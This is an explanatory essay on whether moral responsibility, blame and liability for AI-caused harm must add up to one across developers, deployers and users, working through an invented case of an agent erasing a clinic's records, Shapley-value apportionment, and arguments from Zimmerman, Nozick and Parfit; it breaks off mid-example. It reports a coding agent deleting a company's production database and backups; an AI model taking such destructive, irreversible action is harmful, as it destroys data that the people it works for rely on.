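# Must responsibility for AI-caused harm add up to one across contributors?

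## Responsibility, blame and liability, and what could add up to one

Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) usually has several human contributors. One company trains the AI model, another builds a product on it, and a user gives the product an instruction. When the product does damage, people ask how responsible each contributor is, and they often answer in percentages, such as 50 for the first company, 30 for the second and 20 for the user. The figures total 100 because people assume that every outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, which the contributors share. Any view on which the shares for one outcome total exactly 100 per cent is a fixed-sum model. On the rival view there is no fixed total, and two or three contributors can each be fully responsible for the same harm. The disagreement matters in practice because, under a fixed-sum model, anything that raises one contributor's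 share benefits the others as a group by lowering their combined share.

People often talk as if responsibility had a fixed total, which they can "share" or "shift" onto somebody else. A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy uses the same assumption. A patient who feels guilty about a past event draws a pie chart and gives everyone involved a slice, and the patient's own slice comes out smaller than their guilt had led them to expect.

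### The records case

Suppose that a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, to tidy its file storage. The developer is the company that built the AI model inside the agent. The deployer is the software company that configured the agent and put it into service. The user is a bookkeeper who gives it instructions. One day the agent erases the records of a client, a dental clinic, and the clinic spends $90,000 rebuilding them. Each of the three parties had made a mistake:

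- The developer skipped a test on old file formats, so the model wrongly labels the clinic's records as obsolete.
- The deployer typed seven days instead of seven years as the period for which the agent must keep records.
- The user approved a list of files for deletion without opening it.

Each lapse produces one signal in favour of deletion: an "obsolete" label, an expired retention period, or an approval. A rule in the storage software determines which signals are enough for deletion. The developer, the deployer and the user neither chose this rule nor had reason to look at it. We can vary the rule, writing D, P and U for their respective lapses.

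| Pattern | The agent erases the records if | Whose care alone would have saved them |
|---|---|---|
| (a) All three needed | D and P and U | Anyone's |
| (b) Any one enough | D or P or U | Nobody's |
| (c) Developer plus one | D and (P or U) | Only the developer's |

Pattern (a) is joint causation, in which each lapse was necessary for the harm and the lapses were sufficient only together. Pattern (b) is overdetermination, in which each lapse was sufficient on its own, so removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Pattern (c) mixes the two. The records would have survived without the developer's lapse, but given that lapse, either the deployer's or the user's was enough to cause the harm. Each party did, knew and intended the same things in every version, so any difference in its responsibility between versions must come from the causal structure.

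Lawyers usually begin with a test whose result depends on which of these patterns applies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains that causation typically requires showing that the harm would not have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct. All three parties meet the test in pattern (a), and only the developer meets it in pattern (c). In pattern (b) no party meets it, so the test on its own would identify no cause even though all three were careless. Counting but-for causes is therefore a poor way to work out shares.

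The case is invented but realistic. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a software company that mainly serves car rental firms, in about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS has since recovered the data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, put less weight on the model's decision than on the systems around it. The infrastructure provider, Railway, let a single call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. Access tokens with broad permissions also let the agent reach across environments. Supply chains can be longer still. The Law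 Commission also includes firms that prepare training data, firms that fit a model into other software, and firms that sell the finished system without having designed it.

The agent did the erasing, but the clinic could not sue it, because current law does not treat it as a person. The Law Commission notes that AI systems in England and Wales have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, reasoned in July 2026 that responsibility has to fall on others because AI systems cannot themselves be liable, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a state legislator is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody may use it to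 avoid criminal liability. These legal positions do not settle whether an AI agent could bear moral responsibility.

### Four things that a share can be a share of

Somebody who gives the deployer "30 per cent of the responsibility" might mean any of four things.

**Causal contribution** is how much an event did to bring the outcome about. Storms and software faults have it as well as people. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, measures it with probabilities. Take a car crash with two causes that sufficed only together, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm, and hold the other circumstances fixed. Let the probability of a crash be 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm. Each cause's contribution is its own probability divided by the sum of both, which gives 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 for the drunkenness and 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18 for the rain. (The original article had the two equations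 reversed, and *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) supplies the right ones.)

These contributions add up to one because the formula divides each by their total. This holds only within a single set of causes that were sufficient together. In pattern (b), each of the three lapses is such a set by itself, so each has a contribution of one, and the formula does not require dividing again across the three.

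Anyone using such a measure also has to decide what counts as a cause. The agent could not have erased anything without electricity, yet nobody gives the power company a share of the responsibility. When people assign responsibility, they tend to take whatever was normal or proper for granted and count departures from it as causes. The three lapses are such departures. The deletion rule is harder to classify. If it had been a reckless rule that somebody chose, there would be a fourth contributor and the shares would change.

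**Moral responsibility** for an outcome is the relation between a person and an event that allows others to blame the person for it, question them about it or hold them liable for it. It requires more than causation. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (Vallentyne 2010) argues that someone who flicks a light switch that another person has secretly wired to a bomb causes the explosion but is not responsible for it. Vallentyne's conditions for responsibility are an autonomous choice, a suitable causal link from the choice to the outcome, and a belief about that link that the person had or should have had. In Kaiserman's account, responsibility has three closely related dimensions, each of which comes in degrees.

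The causal dimension is the strength of the connection between the act and the outcome. For Vallentyne, it depends on how much the choice raised the chance of the outcome, so a person who punctures a tyre in excellent condition is more responsible for the flat than one who punctures a tyre that was about to fail. The agential dimension is how far the act was the person's own, which Kaiserman understands as sensitivity to reasons for and against it. If the bookkeeper's employer demanded hundreds of approvals an hour under threat of dismissal, the bookkeeper's connection to the approval might be weaker, though Vallentyne holds that threats typically reduce responsibility without removing it.

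The epistemic dimension is about foresight. A woman who walks her dog on a bright day is not responsible for its death if lightning strikes it, because she could not reasonably have foreseen that. But she need not have foreseen the exact outcome to be responsible. Arguably, it is enough that she knew, or should have known, that her conduct carried a large enough risk of that kind of outcome. English negligence law is similar, and the Law Commission applies it to the example of a domestic robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish. Its makers could say they had no way to predict this, but a machine that moves around near an infant might obviously hurt the infant somehow. The Commission asks whether every harm from an unpredictable system then counts as foreseeable, since "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected."

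All three dimensions describe one person's relation to one event. None of them concerns whether anyone else is also responsible, and the argument that several people can each be fully responsible starts from that fact.

**Blameworthiness** is how much blame a person deserves, and it depends on duties and motives as well as on responsibility for the outcome. An engineer who deliberately erases one client's records, as the only way to stop a virus from destroying the records of a hundred others, is responsible for the loss and probably deserves praise. A person can also deserve blame without being responsible for a harm. Vallentyne imagines two people who throw identical rocks at a window with the same intention, but a gust of wind carries one rock wide. Only one thrower is responsible for a broken window in the usual sense, yet Vallentyne thinks the gust should not affect how much we blame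 them. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper who approved an unread list deserves the same blame under all three deletion rules, and would deserve as much under a fourth rule that happened to save the files. Philosophers disagree about this, since many people do blame a person more when bad luck leads to harm.

**Liability** is a legal duty to pay or to suffer another sanction, and it has its own rules. In the robot example, makers who took all reasonable precautions would not be liable in negligence even if the injury was foreseeable, because they would have breached no duty. The task of putting things right also does not always fall on whoever is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes a forward-looking responsibility to remedy a harm and prevent another, which might fall on whoever is most capable of doing so. In the records case,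 that could be the deployer if it controls the storage, regardless of its part in the loss.

Liability also differs from responsibility in a way that matters for addition, because what one person owes can depend on who else is responsible, even if that person's degree of responsibility does not. Once the developer has paid the clinic $60,000, the bookkeeper can owe it at most $30,000, though the bookkeeper's connection to the erased files has not changed. Liability may also depend on others' responsibility where no money is at stake. If the only way to avert a threat is to harm one of two people who brought it about, many philosophers think the harm should fall on the more responsible person, however responsible the other is.

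### The exact claim

We can give each contributor *i* a degree of moral responsibility *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 is full responsibility for the whole outcome. The sum-to-one claim is that whenever anyone is responsible for an outcome, the degrees of everyone responsible for it satisfy Σ*r*ᵢ = 1. The claim needs slightly different wording for the other three quantities.

| Quantity | What the sum-to-one claim asserts about the records case |
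|---|---|
| Causal contribution | The contributions of all the causes of the loss, human or not, total 1 |
| Moral responsibility | If anyone is responsible for the loss, the degrees of everyone responsible for it total 1 |
| Blameworthiness | The loss fixes an amount of deserved blame, and what the contributors deserve for it totals that amount |
| Liability | The amounts that the liable parties finally pay to make good the loss total $90,000 |

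If degrees of moral responsibility must add up to one, a fully responsible person is the only responsible person, since a degree of 1 leaves 0 for everyone else. And if investigators find another contributor with a degree above zero, at least one earlier figure was too high.

The claim that responsibility must add up to one is much stronger than the fact that scores can be scaled to total one. Any set of scores will total one if each is divided by their sum. Three parties who are each fully responsible, with scores of 1, 1 and 1, get a third each, and so do three parties with scores of 0.2. A jury that assigns a third of the fault to each defendant has compared them with one another and may have said nothing about whether any of them was responsible for the whole loss. So the percentages on a verdict form are not evidence that responsibility must add up to one. Vallentyne gives an example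 of a measure without a fixed total. When two people simultaneously shoot a victim through the heart, and both were very unlikely to fire, each raises the chance of the death by about 98 percentage points, and Vallentyne does not add the two figures together.

Some of the four claims can also be true while others are false. In the car crash, the causal contributions add up to one only if the rainstorm's 0.18 is included, and rain cannot be responsible for anything. If responsibility followed causal contribution, the driver would be responsible to degree 0.82 and nobody would hold the remainder, so the causal claim would be true and the moral one false. Anyone defending a fixed-sum model has to assign the other 0.18 to the driver or explain where it went. The problem is more serious with an AI agent, because people may well be inclined to give it a share of the responsibility. In a fixed-sum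 model, any share it gets reduces the total left for the developer, the deployer and the user, and the clinic cannot collect any compensation from the agent.

Philosophers dispute whether a group, such as a company, can be blameworthy separately from its members, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both sides. If the developer and its negligent test manager can both be responsible, a fixed-sum model needs a rule for whether the manager's share is part of the company's or reduces it.

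### Why money looks different

The claim that shares must add up to one seems obvious for compensation, because each dollar one party pays reduces what the others must pay. The clinic lost $90,000. If the deployer pays $60,000 of that, $30,000 remains, and once that is paid the clinic has no loss to claim for.

Even for compensation, the total comes from the size of the loss and a rule against paying for it twice, and it limits only what the victim can collect. Under joint and several liability, the clinic could demand the whole $90,000 from any one of three liable parties, so their legal exposure would add up to $270,000 although it could collect only $90,000. The parties' shares can also add up to less than the loss. Kaiserman argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree to which the wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. On that principle, the drunk driver would pay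 about 82 per cent of the damage, and the victim would bear the part due to the rain. Punishment has no such ceiling, because a regulator that fines all three parties is imposing separate fines rather than dividing up one.

Blame resembles compensation even less. The clinic's owner can resent the deployer without resenting the developer any less. Each party also has its own answerability, the duty to explain or justify its conduct to those it harmed, and one party's explanation does not discharge another's duty. Even if the developer fully explains the skipped test, the clinic may still be owed an account of the unread list.

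That does not refute the fixed-sum model for blame. Somebody could hold that deserved blame must be proportional to the harm, and that three people who each take full blame for one loss together receive three times the blame it warrants. This position is intelligible and probably explains some of the unease about blaming everybody fully. But it needs a reason to think that proportionality applies to the group's total blame rather than to each person's separately, and the fact that a debt is paid only once is not such a reason.

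## Dividing a fixed total with the Shapley value

A fixed-sum model needs a rule for setting each share. The best-developed rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of economics that studies how to split the gains or costs of a joint activity. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

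What a contributor adds depends on who has already joined, so the formula needs a figure for every possible group. For legal cases, Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, use the damage that a group would have caused if everyone outside it had behaved properly. They write this as v(S) for a group S. Only v(N), the figure for the full list N of wrongdoers, describes something that happened. The other figures are counterfactual, and somebody has to estimate them. With n wrongdoers on the list, the share of wrongdoer *i* is

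φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of members in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is *i*'s marginal contribution to the group, the extra damage when *i* joins. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all orderings of the contributors in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

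### The records case, one order at a time

In pattern (c), the agent erases the clinic's records if the developer's lapse combines with either of the others. The formula starts with everybody behaving properly and adds the three lapses one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In the order developer, deployer, user, the developer's lapse does no damage by itself, the deployer's lapse then brings about the whole loss, and the user's lapse adds nothing. For that order, the formula assigns the entire loss to the deployer. The table shows whose lapse brings about the loss in each order.

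| Order of joining | (a) All three needed | (b) Any one enough | (c) Developer plus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, P, U | U | D | P |
| D, U, P | P | D | U |
| P, D, U | U | P | D |
| P, U, D | D | P | D |
| U, D, P | P | U | D |
| U, P, D | D | U | D |
| **Shares of D, P, U** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Each party owes $30,000 in patterns (a) and (b). In pattern (c), the developer owes $60,000 and the other two owe $15,000 each. Ferey and Dehez get the same fractions as in pattern (c) for a fish pond that becomes lethal above 75 units of a chemical, when one firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each.

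Patterns (a) and (b) give equal shares because each party comes last in as many orders as it comes first. When all three lapses are necessary, the last party to join brings about the loss, and when any one is enough, the first does. More generally, every Shapley value stays the same if we ask which groups could have prevented the loss by themselves instead of which groups could have caused it by themselves. This swap turns joint causation into overdetermination and vice versa, so the formula gives both the same shares.

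Other cases from Ferey and Dehez's article have the same ambiguity. Three people lean on a parked car, and any two of them are enough to push it off a mountain. Each gets 1/3, so that share can belong to someone who could have prevented the loss alone, someone who could have caused it alone, or someone who could have done neither. In another case, a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight, a train weighs 10, and three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. The formula gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same shares as in pattern (c). But the person who left the heavy weight was sufficient and not necessary for the collapse, while the developer who gets 2/3 in pattern (c) was necessary and not sufficient.

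The clinic might well care about the difference, because the bookkeeper could have saved the records by reading the list in pattern (a) but not in pattern (b). A defender of the formula can reply that the shares only compare the contributors with one another, but then a share does not measure how responsible a person is for the loss.

### Why this formula and not another

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. All four are easier to accept when dividing money than when dividing blame.

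The shares must add up to the total, a condition game theorists call efficiency. Ferey and Dehez take it to mean that the wrongdoers together pay the victim exactly the full damage. Applied to moral responsibility, efficiency is the claim that the contributors' shares must add up to one.

Symmetry requires that contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares. When the formula is used to divide blame, this leaves out everything except causal role. If the deployer had typed seven days out of spite and the user had approved the list out of tiredness, the formula would still give them equal shares in all three patterns. The economist Peyton Young warned that symmetry is implausible when the parties differ in some other way that we think should affect the division.

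A contributor who adds nothing to any group must get no share. Ferey and Dehez imagine Smith speeding on a distant highway while the others push the car off the mountain. Smith may deserve blame for speeding, but he has no share in the loss of the car. This condition is hard to dispute if the shares concern responsibility for an outcome rather than blameworthiness in general.

The last condition, additivity, requires that dividing two separate losses and adding up each contributor's shares give the same result as dividing the combined loss. Napel and Welter (2022) argue for something similar in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, where firms in a price-fixing cartel split the compensation they owe. They argue that the proportions should not depend on the currency or on whether a court handles several damages separately or jointly. Additivity is less natural for blame. If the unread list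 had contained the records of ten similar clinics, additivity would make the bookkeeper's total ten times as large, even though the carelessness would still consist of a single approval. Anyone who thinks that blame depends on the quality of a person's conduct will reject that result.

In 1985 Young derived the same formula from another set of conditions. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added monotonicity, which requires that a contributor's share fall only if at least one of its marginal contributions falls. A contributor's share then depends only on its own marginal contributions. This fits the common view that people should not be able to reduce their share of blame by pointing to someone else's misconduct. The protection is limited, though, because someone else's conduct can change a person's marginal contributions.

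Both proofs assume efficiency, meaning that the shares exhaust the total, and then derive what the shares must be. They therefore don't establish that the total must be fixed, and critics who think that fixed totals rest on a fallacy can accept the mathematics and reject efficiency. Efficiency alone doesn't determine Shapley's formula, because an equal split and several other rules that economists have studied also exhaust the total.

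### Dividing damages among wrongdoers

Courts often have to divide a loss that grew in stages. In Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, the model for such cases has one wrongdoer cause an initial damage d₁, a second aggravate it by d₂, and a third aggravate it by d₃. Each later damage would not have happened without the earlier wrongs. The Shapley value then divides every layer equally among the people who were necessary for it:

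- The first wrongdoer pays d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3.
- The second pays d₂/2 + d₃/3.
- The third pays d₃/3.

Nobody pays for damage that occurred before their own act. The weights can also be unequal, so that a court can charge more to the party that behaved worse.

Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors employed by a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The court attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It charged the bank with all of the sum for the fall and 25 per cent of the sum for the amputation, £81,947 in total, and the trust with the remaining 75 per cent, £84,006. With equal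 weights, they would have split the amputation sum evenly, so the bank would have paid £109,949 in total and the trust £56,004.

Ferey and Dehez describe the court's reasoning as a weighted Shapley value, and the arithmetic does match. But the 25 and 75 per cent came from the judges' view of who was more to blame, not from the formula. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey 2013) calls a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and shows that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. The weighted formula can therefore describe nearly any decision that a sensible court might reach, so the match was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that courts think in Shapley values.

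A judgment is acceptable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused without the others, and at most the additional damage that resulted from its participation. In pattern (a), each party alone would have caused no damage, and each one's participation added the full $90,000. Each may therefore pay anything from zero to $90,000, so any division that adds up to the loss is acceptable.

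In pattern (b) the limits contradict each other. Each party must pay at least $90,000 because it would have caused the whole loss alone, but can pay no more than zero because it made no difference given the other two. No division satisfies both limits. In pattern (c) only one division does, and it makes the developer pay everything. Ferey and Dehez write that the same result in the fish pond case "could hardly be considered fair", and they prefer the Shapley value's 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A fixed total therefore causes the most trouble in cases of overdetermination like (b), where the formula still gives each party 1/3, but only by averaging over limits that no division of $90,000 can satisfy.

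For compensation, this drawback may be acceptable. A fixed total ensures that three defendants together are charged for the whole loss, and only once. Even in pattern (b), where no one counts as a cause under the but-for test, everyone who was careless pays something. The shares also rank the parties, so in pattern (c) a court could order the developer to pay four times as much as the user and give a reason for the difference.

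The effect of a fixed total on people's incentives to take care is less clear. Ferey and Dehez report that under some conditions the cheapest way to prevent accidents is to make the wrongdoers together pay more than the loss, and they accept that their approach gives up some deterrence for fairness. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, by contrast, presents a model in which the Shapley value gives injurers the best possible incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation.

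### Responsibility in systems of many agents

Computer scientists have adapted the formula to systems with several agents, whether people or programs. An early version appears in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021), which replaces the damage a group would have caused with the group's power to prevent the outcome. A group scores 1 if it could have prevented the outcome and 0 if not, and the Shapley value turns these scores into individual shares. The shares total 1 except in unusual cases, such as when even all the agents together could not have prevented the outcome.

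The same people can get very different shares depending on whether we count their power before anyone acts or their power when their turn comes. Suppose three accident victims need help and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Before anyone acts, each bystander has a 1/4 share in a death, because any three of them could save everyone. Now suppose bystanders 1 and 3 help, but bystanders 2 and 4 do not. Bystander 4's share is then 1, because only bystander 4 was in a position to know that helping would save the last victim.

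Baier and colleagues also define a purely causal share, which ignores what people knew and holds the others' behaviour fixed. If only bystander 1 helps, and the rest would have refused whatever happened, bystanders 2, 3 and 4 get 1/3 each. But if bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3's example, the shares become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Bystander 2's share is halved, even though in both versions bystander 2 did and knew the same things and needed another helper to save everyone. That is defensible as a measure of influence, but it seems odd as a measure of how responsible bystander 2 is for the death, since the only change was in how bystander 4 would have reacted to bystander 3. Baier and colleagues do not offer their figures as measures of blame. They avoid the word "blameworthiness" and intend the values to compare players within one game, not across games.

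Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. To calculate v(S), Mu and Najib keep the actual behaviour of the agents in S and assume that all agents outside S do whatever makes the harm least likely. This gives four figures:

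| Cars that behave as they actually did | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| First car only | Second car brakes | 0.6 |
| Second car only | First car brakes | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

If the first car joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, and if it joins second, from 0.2 to 1. Its degree of responsibility is the average of the two increases, ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.64. The second car's degree is ½ × 0.08 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.24. The first car's degree is higher because its brakes were more likely to work, so its failure to use them raised the probability more.

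The degrees total 0.88 rather than 1 because a crash had a probability of 0.12 even if both cars did their best, and Mu and Najib distribute only the avoidable part. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both would have a degree of 0. Unlike the rainstorm's portion in the drunk driver's crash, the snow's portion is excluded from the total, so it doesn't have to be assigned to anyone. The total is still fixed in advance, but it equals the share of the risk that the agents could have removed. Dividing each degree by 0.88 gives percentages of about 73 and 27, but this hides the role of the snow.

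The assumption about people outside the group can greatly change the shares. Ferey and Dehez assume that outsiders merely avoid wrongdoing, whereas Mu and Najib assume that they do the best thing available, even if they had no duty to do it. Suppose the bookkeeper could have copied the clinic's records to a separate drive, although nobody expected this, and neither company could have done the same. In pattern (b), under Mu and Najib's rule, no group without the bookkeeper causes a loss, because a bookkeeper outside the group makes the copy. Every group with the bookkeeper still causes the loss, so the bookkeeper's degree is 1 and the two companies get 0. Under Ferey and Dehez's assumption, all three would still get 1/3. Mu and Najib's measure does not track blame, since it can give everything to a person for omitting an optional precaution, and they state that formalising moral responsibility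 is not their aim.

Engineers also use the formula on teams of large language model agents, mostly to improve the teams. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) splits a system's success or failure score into a reward for each agent, which can be negative if the agent's actions lowered the team's performance. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with causal inference to find the agent behind a failure. A fixed total makes sense here because there is one score to distribute.

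The counterfactual figures are a practical problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that methods of this kind take their values from altered runs of the system rather than the actual run. An investigator would also need a figure for every possible group of contributors, which means seven figures for three contributors and 1,023 for ten.

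### Who is on the list

All of these calculations start from a list of contributors, and the shares depend on who is on it. In pattern (b), where any one lapse is enough, three careless parties get 1/3 each, ten would get 1/10, and a hundred would get 1/100. This is harmless when dividing money, since the clinic still receives $90,000. But if the shares measure moral responsibility, the bookkeeper becomes less responsible for the erased records with each additional careless party, even though the bookkeeper's act alone would have destroyed them.

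Shares can change even when no new wrongdoer appears. Suppose the deployer's system consists of two AI agents that both read the same mistyped retention period, and either agent can trigger the deletion. If we list the agents separately in pattern (b), there are four contributors with 1/4 each. The user's share drops from 1/3 to 1/4, or from $30,000 to $22,500, and the deployer's total rises to 1/2. If instead the agents can trigger the deletion only when both flag the files, the deployer's total falls to 1/6 and the developer's and user's shares rise to 5/12 each, even though the deployer made the same single typing error in both cases.

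| Pattern | User's share if the deployer counts once | If it counts as two agents and either is enough | If it counts as two agents and both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All three needed | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| (b) Any one enough | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| (c) Developer plus one | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Researchers have studied this problem in data markets, where a seller can pose as several sellers to collect more money. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when each contribution adds less the more the others have already supplied, as in pattern (b), a participant who duplicates itself never lowers its total Shapley payment and may raise it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which contributions are useful only together and a provider that splits in two gets 2/3 of the payment.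 It also proves that no rule can match the Shapley value exactly on every list and guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. This holds even when every group's value is either 0 or 1, as in the records case.

The incentives are reversed for blame. A company wants a small share, so it would like its rivals counted as many contributors and its own system counted in whichever way lowers its total. Removing a contributor matters as much as adding one. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, one participant who had to reassign an AI system's share of the fault added 15 percentage points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's.

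The obvious remedy is to group agents by owner, so that the deployer counts once however many agents it runs. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the Shapley value that treats groups of components as single players once somebody has specified the groups. Grouping by owner restores the original shares in every row of the table for the records case. It also removes the temptation to redraw a system diagram after an accident, and it is probably the right way to divide a bill among companies.

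But grouping helps only if ownership is the right basis for it. Suppose the developer buys the deployer before the accident and nothing else changes. Grouped by owner, there are now two parties. In patterns (a) and (b), the user's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In pattern (c), it falls from 1/6 to 0, because the merged company's two lapses are enough to erase the records and the user's lapse no longer adds anything to any group. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) studies the same effect in voting, where players can sometimes gain by merging into a bloc. A bookkeeper who approved a list without reading it could thus become more responsible for the loss, or not responsible at all, because of a takeover they had never heard of.

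Grouping by owner also treats everyone inside a company as one contributor. If the developer's test manager and chief engineer both decided to skip the test on old file formats, a separate calculation has to divide the developer's share between them. Some agents have no obvious owner, such as a freely available model that a user runs with another firm's tools. In each of these cases, somebody has to decide who counts as one contributor before anyone can apply the formula, and the reasons for that decision have to come from law or morality.

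## The case that several people can each be fully responsible

Under the Shapley value, a bookkeeper who approved an unread list in pattern (b) bears a third of the responsibility, but only a tenth if seven more careless people are involved. The bookkeeper's approval is the same in both cases and would have destroyed the records in both. Several philosophers would object to the fixed total itself, not just to one formula for dividing it. In their view, two people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, so their degrees of responsibility total two.

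### Zimmerman's pie and Nozick's bucket

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's short 1985 article *Sharing Responsibility*. Zimmerman wrote that when we say two people share responsibility, we tend to suggest that each has less of it because the other has some, as if they had cut up a pie. He denied that this ever happens. If somebody acting alone would be responsible for a harm, adding a second wrongdoer does not make the first person less responsible. An excuse or a justification might, or a condition such as severe mental illness that exempts a person from responsibility altogether, but the mere presence of another wrongdoer is none of these. So a bookkeeper who tells the clinic that the deployer was careless too has not given it a reason to complain less about the bookkeeper, even though it can now complain about the deployer as well.

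Zimmerman's conclusion depends on a distinction between full and sole responsibility. "Fully" describes how responsible a person is for an outcome, and "solely" describes how many people are responsible for it. People often confuse the two. For example, a government that calls its enemy fully responsible for a war usually means to deny any responsibility of its own. For Zimmerman, a second wrongdoer can add responsibility without reducing the first's. He wrote that "responsibility may be multiplied", and Kiener applies this remark to harm caused by AI systems in *AI and Responsibility* (2024).

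The political philosopher Robert Nozick rejected fixed totals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that "Responsibility is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". He was discussing people who talk others into committing crimes. One argument for letting the persuader off treats the responsibility for each act as a fixed amount, measured by the punishment for it. The person who carried out the crime can receive that punishment in full, which leaves no responsibility for the persuader. But two people who murder a third together may each receive as many years in prison as somebody who murders alone.

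The example shows that punishment has no fixed total. It is weaker evidence about responsibility for the death, because we might give both murderers a full sentence for what each of them intended, whatever their shares in the outcome. Nozick treats compensation differently, writing a few pages later that it would be unjust to an offender if several people each exacted it in full.

Each person's responsibility could also shrink as more people become involved without the shares adding up to one. If each of *n* wrongdoers were responsible to degree 1/√*n*, a hundred of them would each be responsible to degree 1/10, for a total of 10. The term "ethical dilutionism", from the title of Mellema's *Shared responsibility and ethical dilutionism* (1985), fits any view on which adding people reduces each person's responsibility. Refuting the fixed-sum model would not refute views like this one. Zimmerman's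 argument, if it works, refutes them too, since it implies that the number of other wrongdoers doesn't affect how responsible each person is.

### Parfit's miners

Derek Parfit also argued against fixed shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by asking what happens when people use them to decide what to do. On what he called the share-of-the-total view, each person who acts with others produces an equal share of the good they do together. Parfit imagined a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can save them all by standing together on a platform to raise the lift, so on this view each rescuer's share is 25 lives.

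In one version, a potential rescuer could instead go elsewhere alone and save ten other people, and a fifth person is ready to take their place on the platform. In another version, there is no fifth person, and the rescuer could save fifty people elsewhere.

| | Rescuer's share by joining | Lives saved alone elsewhere | Total saved if the rescuer joins | Total saved if the rescuer goes elsewhere |
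|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth person available | 25 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Nobody else available | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

A rescuer who compares shares chooses wrongly both times, and as a result ten more people die in the first version and fifty more in the second. Parfit proposes asking instead what difference the person's act makes. When nobody else is available, each of the four makes a difference of 100 lives by joining. Those figures total 400, although there were only a hundred miners. This isn't a problem, because each figure compares the rescue with what would have happened if one particular person had stayed away, and nobody has a reason to add the comparisons.

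A defender of shares can answer that Parfit's argument is about how to act rather than how to divide credit. Someone can coherently think that a rescuer deserves credit for 25 lives and should still do whatever saves the most people. This answer preserves shares as a way of dividing credit or blame afterwards, but it means that nobody should use them to decide how to act.

Parfit's argument also gives less support to multiple full responsibility than it might seem to. If five people crowd onto a platform that needs only four, the result would be the same without any one of them, so counting the difference each person makes gives each of them zero. Parfit dealt with such cases by holding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself harms nobody. On this account, two people whose acts were each enough to cause a death have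 both acted wrongly, but it doesn't follow that either is fully responsible for the death.

### Individualism and the three assassins

Kaiserman, whose three dimensions of responsibility are the causal, the agential and the epistemic, gives the argument against fixed totals a more exact form. The argument uses three cases, adapted from a pair in Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017):

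- **One Assassin.** A shoots Victim, who dies.
- **Two Assassins.** A and B both shoot Victim. The bullets strike at the same moment, and either would have killed.
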